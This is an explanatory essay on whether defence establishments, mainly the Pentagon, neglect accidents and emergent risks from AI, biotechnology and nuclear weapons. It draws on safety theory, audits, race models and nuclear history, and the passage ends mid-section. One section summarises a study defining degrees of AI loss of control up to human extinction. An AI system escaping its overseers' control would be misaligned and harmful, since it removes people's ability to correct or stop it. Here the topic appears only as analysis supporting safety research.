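# Do National Security Establishments Pay Enough Attention to Accidents and Emergent Risks from Advanced Technology, and Can They Be Persuaded To?

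## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A national security establishment consists of a country's defence ministry, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the officials who direct them. These institutions exist mainly to deal with enemies, but they also own some of the most dangerous technology in the world, which can do harm without any enemy action. Since the 1950s, some people inside and outside government have argued that these institutions put a great deal of effort into planning for what an adversary might do, and too little into planning for accidents and other unintended harm.

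Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, applied the argument to newer technologies in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He expected AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems to lead to accidents whose risk nobody could reliably estimate, and asked the American military to shift some of the "immense energy" it invests in preparing for malevolence to planning for inadvertent harm. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for Danzig to take this message to officials, also believed that the national security community should spend more time on emergent risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology.

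The claim is hard to assess because the same institutions run some of the strictest safety programmes. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, which certifies the design, materials, construction and testing of each submarine and keeps the records for the vessel's whole life. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, according to NAVSEA (2025), the command that builds and maintains its ships. Even critics acknowledge this rigour. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, complained that the military was adopting AI "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s". To be plausible, the claim has to be about particular technologies and kinds of accident rather than whether armed forces care about accidents at all.

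### The terms

An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a technology or by the people operating it. The submarine Thresher, for example, flooded during a deep-diving test, sank below the depth its hull could bear, and imploded. American officials usually call such an event a mishap.

An emergent effect is harmful behaviour that arises when parts or systems interact and that nobody could see in any one of them. On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders, although no single program contained an instruction to crash the market.

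Sabotage is deliberate damage. The standard modern example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme; *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts the allegations that the United States and Israel deployed it together. Sabotage belongs beside accidents because the operators of a broken machine may be unable to tell which has happened. But the remedies differ, because a government can threaten a saboteur with retaliation, while deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", as Danzig wrote for CNAS.

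Loss of control means that the people responsible for a technology can no longer direct or stop what it does or where it spreads. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll, exceeded its estimated yield and contaminated more than 600 people with fallout, as Breaking Defense's *Why a human in the loop can't control AI* (2018) recounts. Once the wind was carrying the fallout, nobody could stop it from spreading. The test was also an accident, and the categories often overlap.

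Other writers define "loss of control" more narrowly or more broadly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found no agreement across industries or even within one. In American defence documents alone, the phrase can refer to an adversary seizing a weapon, to stolen information, or to a mishap in air combat. Some definitions for AI require that no clear path back to control exists, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction. Strict loss of control has never happened, so no institution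 has a record of handling it. The claim is easier to test with a definition that includes recoverable cases and covers pathogens and software as well as AI, because it gives an investigator something to examine.

### Who is responsible inside the Pentagon

Most of the public evidence is American. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It contains nine of the country's 18 intelligence organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Responsibility for accidents is divided among several groups whose main work has little in common.

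The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a technical standard, requires the managers who buy each weapon to list its hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, reduce what they can, and have a designated official formally accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The army, navy and air force also run safety centres. Congress placed a Joint Safety Council above these in 2021, and its chair serves as the Pentagon's Director of Safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, however, the Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve the council's decisions.

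A separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions and reports on whether the weapons are effective and suitable for combat.

The Defense Warning Network is responsible for intelligence warning, which means giving decision-makers early notice of trouble. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that governs it, defines this task broadly enough to include accidents. The network is to watch for threats that may emerge "from any circumstance" and to inform debate about the unintended consequences of American plans. But most of its detailed duties concern foreign developments and hostile attacks. Intelligence chiefs, the civilian heads of the services and senior commanders have votes on the network's council, which reserves no seat for a safety or testing office.

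Combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who lead American forces in a region or in a field such as cyber operations, are responsible for war planning. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* explains that they write plans for possible crises in advance, some under classified instructions. The published job descriptions suggest a possible gap, because safety offices try to prevent mishaps in particular systems, while warning and planning staffs focus mostly on events abroad. Both groups could overlook a large accident with a new technology, especially someone else's.

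### Three versions of the claim

Critics often conflate three complaints that have different causes and need different remedies. Comparing a precaution's cost with its expected benefit shows how they differ. Suppose a precaution costs C dollars a year and lowers the yearly probability of an accident by d, and the accident would do H dollars of harm. The precaution is worth buying if d × H is greater than C. To use invented figures, a precaution that costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of a $20 billion accident by 0.001 has an expected saving of $20 million a year, so a careful government would buy it. An establishment might still fail to do so in three ways.

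1. Officials misjudge the probability. If they believe the precaution lowers the risk by one in five thousand, they value it at $4 million and turn it down in good faith. This misjudgement version predicts poor calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities do not match how often things happen. It also predicts that better information will change their decisions.

2. Officials judge the probability correctly but bear too little of the cost. If a quarter of the harm would fall on their own department and the rest on civilians, foreigners or their successors, the precaution is worth only $5 million to them. This cost version predicts strict safety where an institution's own crews would die and laxer safety where outsiders would. Briefings alone should do little here, while laws, penalties and public anger should do more.

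3. Officials want the precaution and cannot carry it out, because they lack staff, methods or authority. This capacity version predicts sound policies with nobody to apply them, and warnings from people who have no power to act.

The capacity version is the easiest to illustrate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's independent test office in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It found that staff cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee 173 weapon programmes and left the remaining officers with more programmes, or with programmes in fields they did not know. An oversight office can also lack authority. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, falls outside the test office's formal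 mandate.

The versions are harder to separate in practice. The test office lost its staff because the Secretary of Defense ordered a reduction in May 2025, so what looks like incapacity from inside the office was a choice made above it. That choice may have rested on a low estimate of the danger, a willingness to let others bear it, or a considered view that slow testing also leads to deaths. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), doubted that the Pentagon would give up new technology whose safety nobody can assure, even in crucial nuclear systems. She added that major losses come at least as much from poor management and flawed decisions as from technical faults.

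Telling these versions of the claim apart matters most when asking whether officials can be persuaded. Speeches and workshops can correct an official's mistaken estimate of a risk, but they cannot by themselves fill a vacant post, and they give an official who already understands the risk no new reason to spend money on reducing it.

### What "enough attention" could mean

An economist would probably start by asking whether spending is proportional to expected harm. That requires a probability, which Danzig thinks nobody can reliably supply for new technologies. It also requires a scale that separates large harms from much larger ones. The worst severity category in the 2012 standard starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, so a fatal helicopter crash and an accidental war would receive the same rating. In December 2024 Congress ordered a new class of "major mishap incidents", with losses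 of at least $500 million, but that class governs how officers investigate an accident afterwards. An outsider also can't easily add up what the Pentagon spends, because the money for operational tests, for instance, comes out of the budget of each weapon under test.

It is simpler to check whether the risk has a named owner. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer holds principal responsibility for AI across the Pentagon, including its safety and trustworthiness, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. But a named owner may have too few staff to do the job. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office responsible for overseeing this work had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Military Times' *New Pentagon group hopes to revitalize effort to reduce mishaps* (2022)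 raised a similar doubt about the Joint Safety Council at its start, noting that technically the council would do nothing the services did not already do.

Another measure is whether plans for an accident exist and whether people rehearse them. A rehearsal can expose problems that could make a plan fail, such as a missing telephone number or a dispute over who is in charge. This measure suits the claim well because Danzig asked for planning as well as prevention, but outsiders can apply it less often than any other.

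The most demanding measure is whether a safety finding can stop a programme. SUBSAFE meets it because a submarine needs a SUBSAFE certificate. The law on operational testing is weaker. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not move a major weapon into full production until the test director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. But others make the decision, so production can go ahead even if the director finds the weapon unsuitable. If the Pentagon sends the weapon into use before deciding on full production, the report may come afterwards.

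None of these measures alone shows whether an establishment pays enough attention. It could have an official in charge of AI accidents who has no staff, or a large safety budget devoted entirely to familiar hazards such as fire and falls. The 2012 standard includes a hazard analysis for whole sets of interacting systems, but the analysis is optional and binds a contractor only when the contract names it. A safety office might therefore follow the rules completely and never examine the emergent effects that worry Danzig. An unused power to stop a programme is also ambiguous evidence, because the engineers may have been careful or the inspectors timid.

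### What the evidence can reach

Theory can explain which institutions would be expected to neglect accidents and why, but not whether they do. Declassified archives are better at showing what officials knew and when, which helps to separate misjudgement from indifference, but archivists release them decades late and only in part. Accident records count outcomes, if somebody has kept them consistently. GAO's *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018) found that the services' safety centres did not collect standardised data for 10 to 17 of the 35 items they had agreed to report. Case studies can trace an accident to causes earlier than crew error. *Machine Failing* (2024), for example, traces accidents involving military software to choices by procurement officials and contractors that had set the operators up to fail. Such studies cannot show how often similar choices led to no accident. Policy documents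 record what leaders ordered, but they are weak evidence of practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes AI projects that officials admit do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own rules. Audits are better evidence of practice, within the limits of what Congress asks and what auditors may publish. Experiments with officers can isolate misjudgement better than any other method, although the participants risk nothing by answering badly. Comparing plans before and after a campaign of persuasion can show that something changed, but rarely proves that the campaign changed it.

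Secrecy can distort this evidence in both directions. It can make an institution look safer than it is by hiding near misses, or negligent by hiding precautions and rehearsed plans. An outsider who finds no public plan for an AI accident has learned little about whether a classified one exists. Some secrecy improves safety. The Joint Safety Council's data may include privileged information that the law protects from disclosure, which encourages crews to speak frankly about their own mistakes. Secrecy also skews comparisons between countries. Americans can read their auditors' complaints, so a government that publishes no audits may look better only because its failures are hidden.

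Claims about rare events are also hard to test because a long period without an accident may reveal little about the underlying risk. If accidents happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/T. No nuclear weapon is known to have exploded by accident with a nuclear yield in roughly eighty years. That record is strong evidence against a rate higher than about one in 27 years, but very weak evidence about lower ones. Officials who put the danger at one in fifty years and those who put it at one in ten thousand can both cite it. New technology requires even more evidence. The Pentagon's standard generally reserves the label "improbable" for mishaps with a probability below one in a million. By the same reasoning, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure to confirm that from experience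 alone.

Even a short accident record can sometimes show that safety has improved. NAVSEA counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963, about one every three years, and only one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE. A change that large is very unlikely to be luck, though it is unclear how much of it is due to SUBSAFE and how much to better submarines. But the comparison depends on the 16 earlier losses. For a technology that has not had a serious accident, investigators have to rely on near misses, audits and what officials say they believe.

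## Why defence organisations might neglect accidents, and why they might not

When a new technology has a short accident record, theory can help predict which institutions will handle it badly, and how. This section begins with Danzig's argument because he addressed it to the officials whose habits are in dispute.

### Danzig's argument

Danzig accepts much of the policy he criticises. The American military wants better technology than any potential adversary has, and he agrees that this can strengthen deterrence. But he distinguishes superiority from security, because a lead in technology does not affect whether software contains a fault or a laboratory leaks.

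A technological lead also tends to be short. Danzig wrote for CNAS that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows" innovation, and the countries that catch up are likely to have lower safety standards and less money to meet them. Their systems then interact with American ones, which creates more ways for things to go wrong. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a case of rapid imitation. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that could each strike several separate targets, and its policymakers assumed nobody would match them for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, using heavier missiles that carried more warheads, and each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. This case supports Danzig's point that technology spreads quickly, but the danger it created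 was a deliberate first strike rather than an accident. Submarines are better evidence that other countries have more accidents. Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control. He expects newer technologies to be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. A warhead cannot copy itself or change its own controlling code, as Breaking Defense reported after interviewing him. Commanders also use computers, unlike warheads, to decide how to use their other weapons.

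Officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", a person who makes the final decision to use force. Danzig thinks this safeguard has "little and declining benefit". A missile-defence crew sees only the software's interpretation of the radar data, so it cannot check the software independently, and it may have very little time. Many operators are new recruits, or officers who change jobs too quickly to become experts. Testing cannot fully make up for these weaknesses, because no test range can reproduce what an enemy will do. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, had similar worries but recommended always keeping humans in the loop, in a report on autonomous weapons described in Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think*. The two views are partly compatible, since a human check can be worth having and still be too weak to rely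 on.

In his recommendations, Danzig assumes that accidents will happen anyway. Besides more planning, he wants designers to include features that limit the damage and speed up recovery. One example is a built-in off switch, such as the date after which Stuxnet stopped working. He argues that designers have to do this early, because adding control once people depend on a technology is extremely expensive and may be impossible. He cites the insecurity of ordinary computer networks as evidence. He also wants the United States to agree on reporting systems, shared controls and joint contingency plans with its opponents, because a pathogen or computer virus that escapes abroad could soon become an American problem.

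The argument is more convincing as a forecast of danger than as evidence of neglect. Its premises concern the size of the danger, and a military could accept all of them while already doing as much as it sensibly can. Showing neglect also requires a reason why capable people would regularly do too little.

### Whether organisations can learn to avoid accidents

The best-known pessimistic theory came out of a civilian accident. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some of the control room's indicators contradicted one another, the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, and its core partly melted. The industry responded with better training, equipment and design. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that these steps were useful but minor.

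Perrow's normal accident theory concerns technologies with two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

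The two properties also require conflicting kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because a small mishap can escalate quickly, while complexity requires decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment. Adding backups may not help either. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals at each joint of its booster rockets, so that the second would hold if the first failed. In January 1986 both failed in the cold. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that confidence in the second seal had contributed to the decision to launch.

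The optimistic reply came from research on aircraft carriers, whose crews land jets on a short, moving deck and have few serious accidents. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* calls this research, by the political scientists Gene Rochlin and Todd La Porte and the psychologist Karlene Roberts, a classic study. They and others described "high-reliability organisations", which have expert staff, worry constantly about failure and study their mistakes. These organisations deal with Perrow's conflict over authority by changing who holds it. Senior officers are in charge in normal times, but in an emergency whoever knows most decides, and experienced workers may ignore a foolish rule.

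Both theories allow for accidents in the first years of a new technology, despite the dispute between their proponents. Perrow's theory predicts accidents wherever a technology is complex and tightly coupled, and the remedy is to simplify the technology, loosen its coupling or do without it. The high-reliability school expects organisations to learn, but its favourite examples depended on experienced operators and stable technical processes, which a new technology lacks. Only the later record can show which theory is right, because accidents should become less common if the high-reliability school is correct.

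The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that organisations would learn from near misses. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he used close calls with American nuclear weapons to compare normal accident theory with high reliability theory. He argued that organisations contain groups with different interests, so a report of a near miss can threaten somebody's budget or career. Investigators may blame an operator and stop there, and secrecy can prevent one unit from hearing about another's mistake. If Sagan is right, an organisation may learn little about a new technology even from frequent near misses.

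When a defence organisation blames an accident on the crew, it can miss faults in the equipment and leave them unfixed. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, according to *Machine Failing*, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Organisations can also miss a danger that nobody is hiding. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how NASA's engineers openly recorded damage to the shuttle's seals. Each flight that returned safely made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who approved the fatal flight sincerely believed that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues describe a similar drift towards accepting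 risk at Three Mile Island and in the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and argue that AI companies are already drifting in the same way. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so the comparison shows how drift happens but, as they acknowledge, not how often it ends badly.

Leveson and colleagues think that both schools misread the evidence. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, and manufacturing among the least. Yet airlines are very safe, while oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make the theory circular. The high-reliability school had a similar problem, because its examples of tightly coupled systems kept safe by good staff were less tightly coupled than they looked. The designers of air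 traffic control had deliberately loosened it by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Crews on carriers could delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers visited.

If so, the danger depends largely on choices that engineers could make differently. Leveson (2019) argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that nuclear command systems avoided catastrophe partly because their designers used conservative methods and kept software out of critical functions. *Machine Failing* makes the related criticism that both theories consider a weapon only after it has entered service. It cites an estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affect safety in military aviation are made at the concept stage.

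The same article describes a missile-defence failure that neither theory explains well, because the cause was simple and the crew had not been careless. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running. An establishment could therefore train its operators well while the offices that design and buy its weapons neglect the risk of accidents.

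### Rare events and short postings

Organisations also get few chances to learn from rare accidents. Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of 20 years without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. An officer who holds a post for three years has a chance of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, of seeing one, so about 97 in 100 officers would leave with a clean record even if none of them did anything about the danger. Their superiors could easily see who had saved money, but would find it very hard to tell the careful officers from the lucky ones.

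The problem is less severe when an organisation has many similar systems and shares their records. If 100 units each run an independent 1 per cent risk of an accident per year, at least one will have an accident in about 63 per cent of years, and a safety centre that collects their reports can learn quickly. Armed forces should therefore find it easier to learn about aircraft crashes than about a hazard that exists in only one or two places.

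Psychology may make the problem worse. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) contrasted people who read the odds of an event, as on a medicine leaflet, with people who learn them from experience, as most do when deciding whether to back up a computer. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to act as if they gave them too little. For example, when people choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to accept the certain loss at first, but after fewer than five rounds they come to prefer the gamble, although the average loss is the same.

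Psychologists disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that participants in the experiments had seen too few rounds, so many had met the rare event less often than its true probability would imply. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that people underweight rare events by more than this sampling error explains. The dispute hardly matters for an officer in a three-year post, who sees a tiny sample on either account, but it matters more for anyone trying to persuade that officer. If the only problem is a small sample, a briefing that gives the true odds could correct it, and could even make the officer worry too much. If people also discount what they have seen, the officer would be harder to persuade with a briefing.

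Years of working with optimistic colleagues probably make people in defence organisations more likely to neglect accidents. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes an American "can-do" culture in which doubts about a project can look like disloyalty or defeatism. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan, declared missile defence so desirable that "we can and will find solutions to any problems". Managers of Future Combat Systems, an army modernisation programme that cost at least $19 billion before its cancellation, felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated. The article is mainly about whether weapons will work, and a weapon that never works can be harmless. But someone who expects a new system to perform as advertised is also likely to underestimate how often it will fail dangerously.

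### When someone else bears the cost

Officials who know the true odds may still skip a precaution if most of the harm would fall on others, as in the cost version of the claim. The more the precaution costs, the larger their own share of the harm must be to justify it to them. Suppose a precaution costs 50 and removes a 1 per cent risk of harm of 10,000, which is an expected harm of 100. Officials whose programme would bear a fifth of the harm would count only 20 and skip the precaution. The programme would have to bear at least half of the harm for the precaution to cover its cost.

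Economists call this a market failure when companies do it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea to AI developers, whose products can harm people who neither make nor buy them. Government departments do not sell their weapons for profit, but their leaders have other interests to protect. Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, came to believe that top officials generally put being re-elected or avoiding condemnation for past actions ahead of public safety. He based this on his time in government and his study of policy catastrophes, a sample that would contain few officials who had put safety first.

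The argument that organisations guard against accidents that harm them seems to predict that an armed force will at least protect its own people. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, complicates that prediction. The programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule and, according to Scharre, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 American service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The people who died belonged to the armed forces but not to the office that cut the tests, so "the military" may be too broad a category for asking who is harmed by an accident. Another factor was that nobody knew how dangerous the aircraft was, which the tests would have helped to find out.

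### Racing against a rival

Competition can lead people to cut back on safety even when they know the risk and would themselves suffer from an accident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the standard model of this. Armstrong and his colleagues had AI in mind, but said the model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

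In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

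If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. Two bitter rivals, with n = 2, e = 1 and μ = 1, each choose s = 1/2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent, although both would prefer that they had both been more careful.

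The model's formulas for this and the other cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams and making skill more important both lower the danger, while adding teams usually raises it. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to take risks.

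These results depend on the strong assumptions that each team makes one choice and cannot react to the others, and that the highest score always wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. The model therefore leaves out the outsiders in the cost argument.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to states and allowed for luck, so that the weaker side sometimes wins. This partly reversed the finding about information. States compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability, but cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. On balance, knowing a rival's capability is less dangerous than knowing only one's own, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first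 atomic bomb to illustrate the danger of overestimating a rival. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The government went ahead partly because it was uncertain about German progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

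Researchers still disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop such a race. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that all players share does not deter them, however large it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, gets a more hopeful result by letting two firms observe and respond to each other. The firms can pause development while safety research catches up, then resume. If the hazard is low, both race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can sustain itself, and at high levels the firms restrain themselves without any outside authority. But restraint becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

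*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If they find out only after a delay, or each strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, they may race until disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh think that both models might apply to competition between the United States and China. If they do, military secrecy is a serious problem, because it might prevent two rivals from restraining each other when they otherwise could.

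Evidence about how people behave in such races is thinner than the theory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival, but this is a conjecture about a future crisis. Scharre argued in 2021 that countries were not in an AI arms race, since AI accounted for only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget. He still worried that officials who believed they were in a race would cut testing, which could happen even if no rival was competing.

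### Why current priorities might be right

There are also good reasons to think that defence officials have their priorities roughly right.

One reason defence organisations might neglect accidents with new technology is that their attention is limited and familiar accidents already kill many people. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, or more than 330 a year, and that accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of military deaths. Suppose a new technology had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, so an official with a few hours to spare might do more good by improving flight training. If the accident could kill a million people with the same probability, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and the official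 should work on the new technology instead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst case could be, and experience is least useful for judging that.

Delaying a new system can also lead to deaths. If a defensive system would save two soldiers a month, six more months of testing would mean twelve more deaths, so the tests would have to prevent more than twelve expected deaths to be worthwhile. Excessive doubt has a long history in weapons buying. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for GPS, the satellite navigation system, because its future users had not formally established a need for it. Nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now depends on it, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. People can misjudge new weapons in either direction, by remembering only the ones that failed or only successes such as GPS.

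Armed forces also have strong reasons to want reliable machines. Commanders do not want weapons they cannot trust, and military specifications often make equipment tougher than its civilian equivalent, though bulkier or harder to use. The Pentagon also tends to adopt new technology slowly. Scharre accepts all this but warns against relying on slowness. A slow programme can still skip a step that would have found a fault. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

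### Malice and error

Defence officials do not seem to neglect rare attacks, so a general tendency to neglect rare events would not fully explain why they might neglect accidents. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shaped American nuclear strategy for decades, as planners prepared for a Soviet strike without warning, which none of them had ever experienced. The scientists who overestimated Germany's bomb project also gave great weight to something that never happened. Officials may take a rare danger seriously when they can imagine an enemy causing it, but underrate a similar danger when the cause would be a mistake.

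There are plausible reasons for such a bias. Intelligence officers work full-time on describing an enemy's intentions, but no equivalent staff attend warning meetings to report on faulty interfaces or leaking filters. Preparing for an accident also means admitting that one's own side could be the cause, whereas preparing for an attack treats it as the victim. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. Defence organisations would tend to ask the first question about warnings of enemy threats and the second about warnings that concern a favourite programme.

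The same pattern appears in debates outside the Pentagon. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that diplomats and experts had concentrated on who would be responsible when a machine chose a target. They had paid less attention to the many other ways such a weapon could fail and hurt people.

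It can be rational to spend more on preventing attacks than on preventing accidents that happen equally often, so a defence budget that does this is not in itself evidence of bias. Enemies, unlike accidents, seek out weaknesses. Suppose a well-guarded base has a 1 per cent yearly chance of being attacked, and would have a 20 per cent chance without its guards. An auditor who saw only the 1 per cent might think the guards a waste, although they lower the risk by 19 percentage points. Defence ministries are also the only institutions that can fight off an invasion, while civilian regulators, hospitals and fire services can deal with many accidents.

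The imbalance matters less where the same precaution guards against both attacks and accidents. A network that recovers quickly from a software fault, for example, will also recover more quickly from sabotage. The imbalance matters most where protection against an attack makes an accident more likely. If a country plans to respond very quickly to a missile warning, it has little time to find out whether the warning is false. Someone who thinks only about the enemy will see the benefit of a quick response but overlook the risk of acting on a false alarm.

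A fair test of the bias would keep the danger the same and change only its cause. One group of officials might plan for a foreign laboratory releasing a pathogen through a broken filter, and another for the same laboratory releasing it on purpose. Both groups would have the same figures for the probability of a release, the likely deaths and the lives each precaution would save. If the second group asked for much more money, the officials would be giving deliberate threats more weight than equally dangerous accidents.

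## Nuclear accidents and false alarms in the declassified record

Nuclear weapons are a good historical test of whether defence officials neglect accidents. The weapons were new, everyone could see that an accident might be catastrophic, and much of what officials wrote to one another at the time is now public.

### What leaders heard

Crews kept the nuclear cores of early American atomic bombs apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before they expected to use it, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. Accidents were common, with five in 1950 alone, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s the armed forces moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the nuclear material built in. These were ready for immediate use,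 but only switches and similar devices kept an accident from causing a nuclear explosion.

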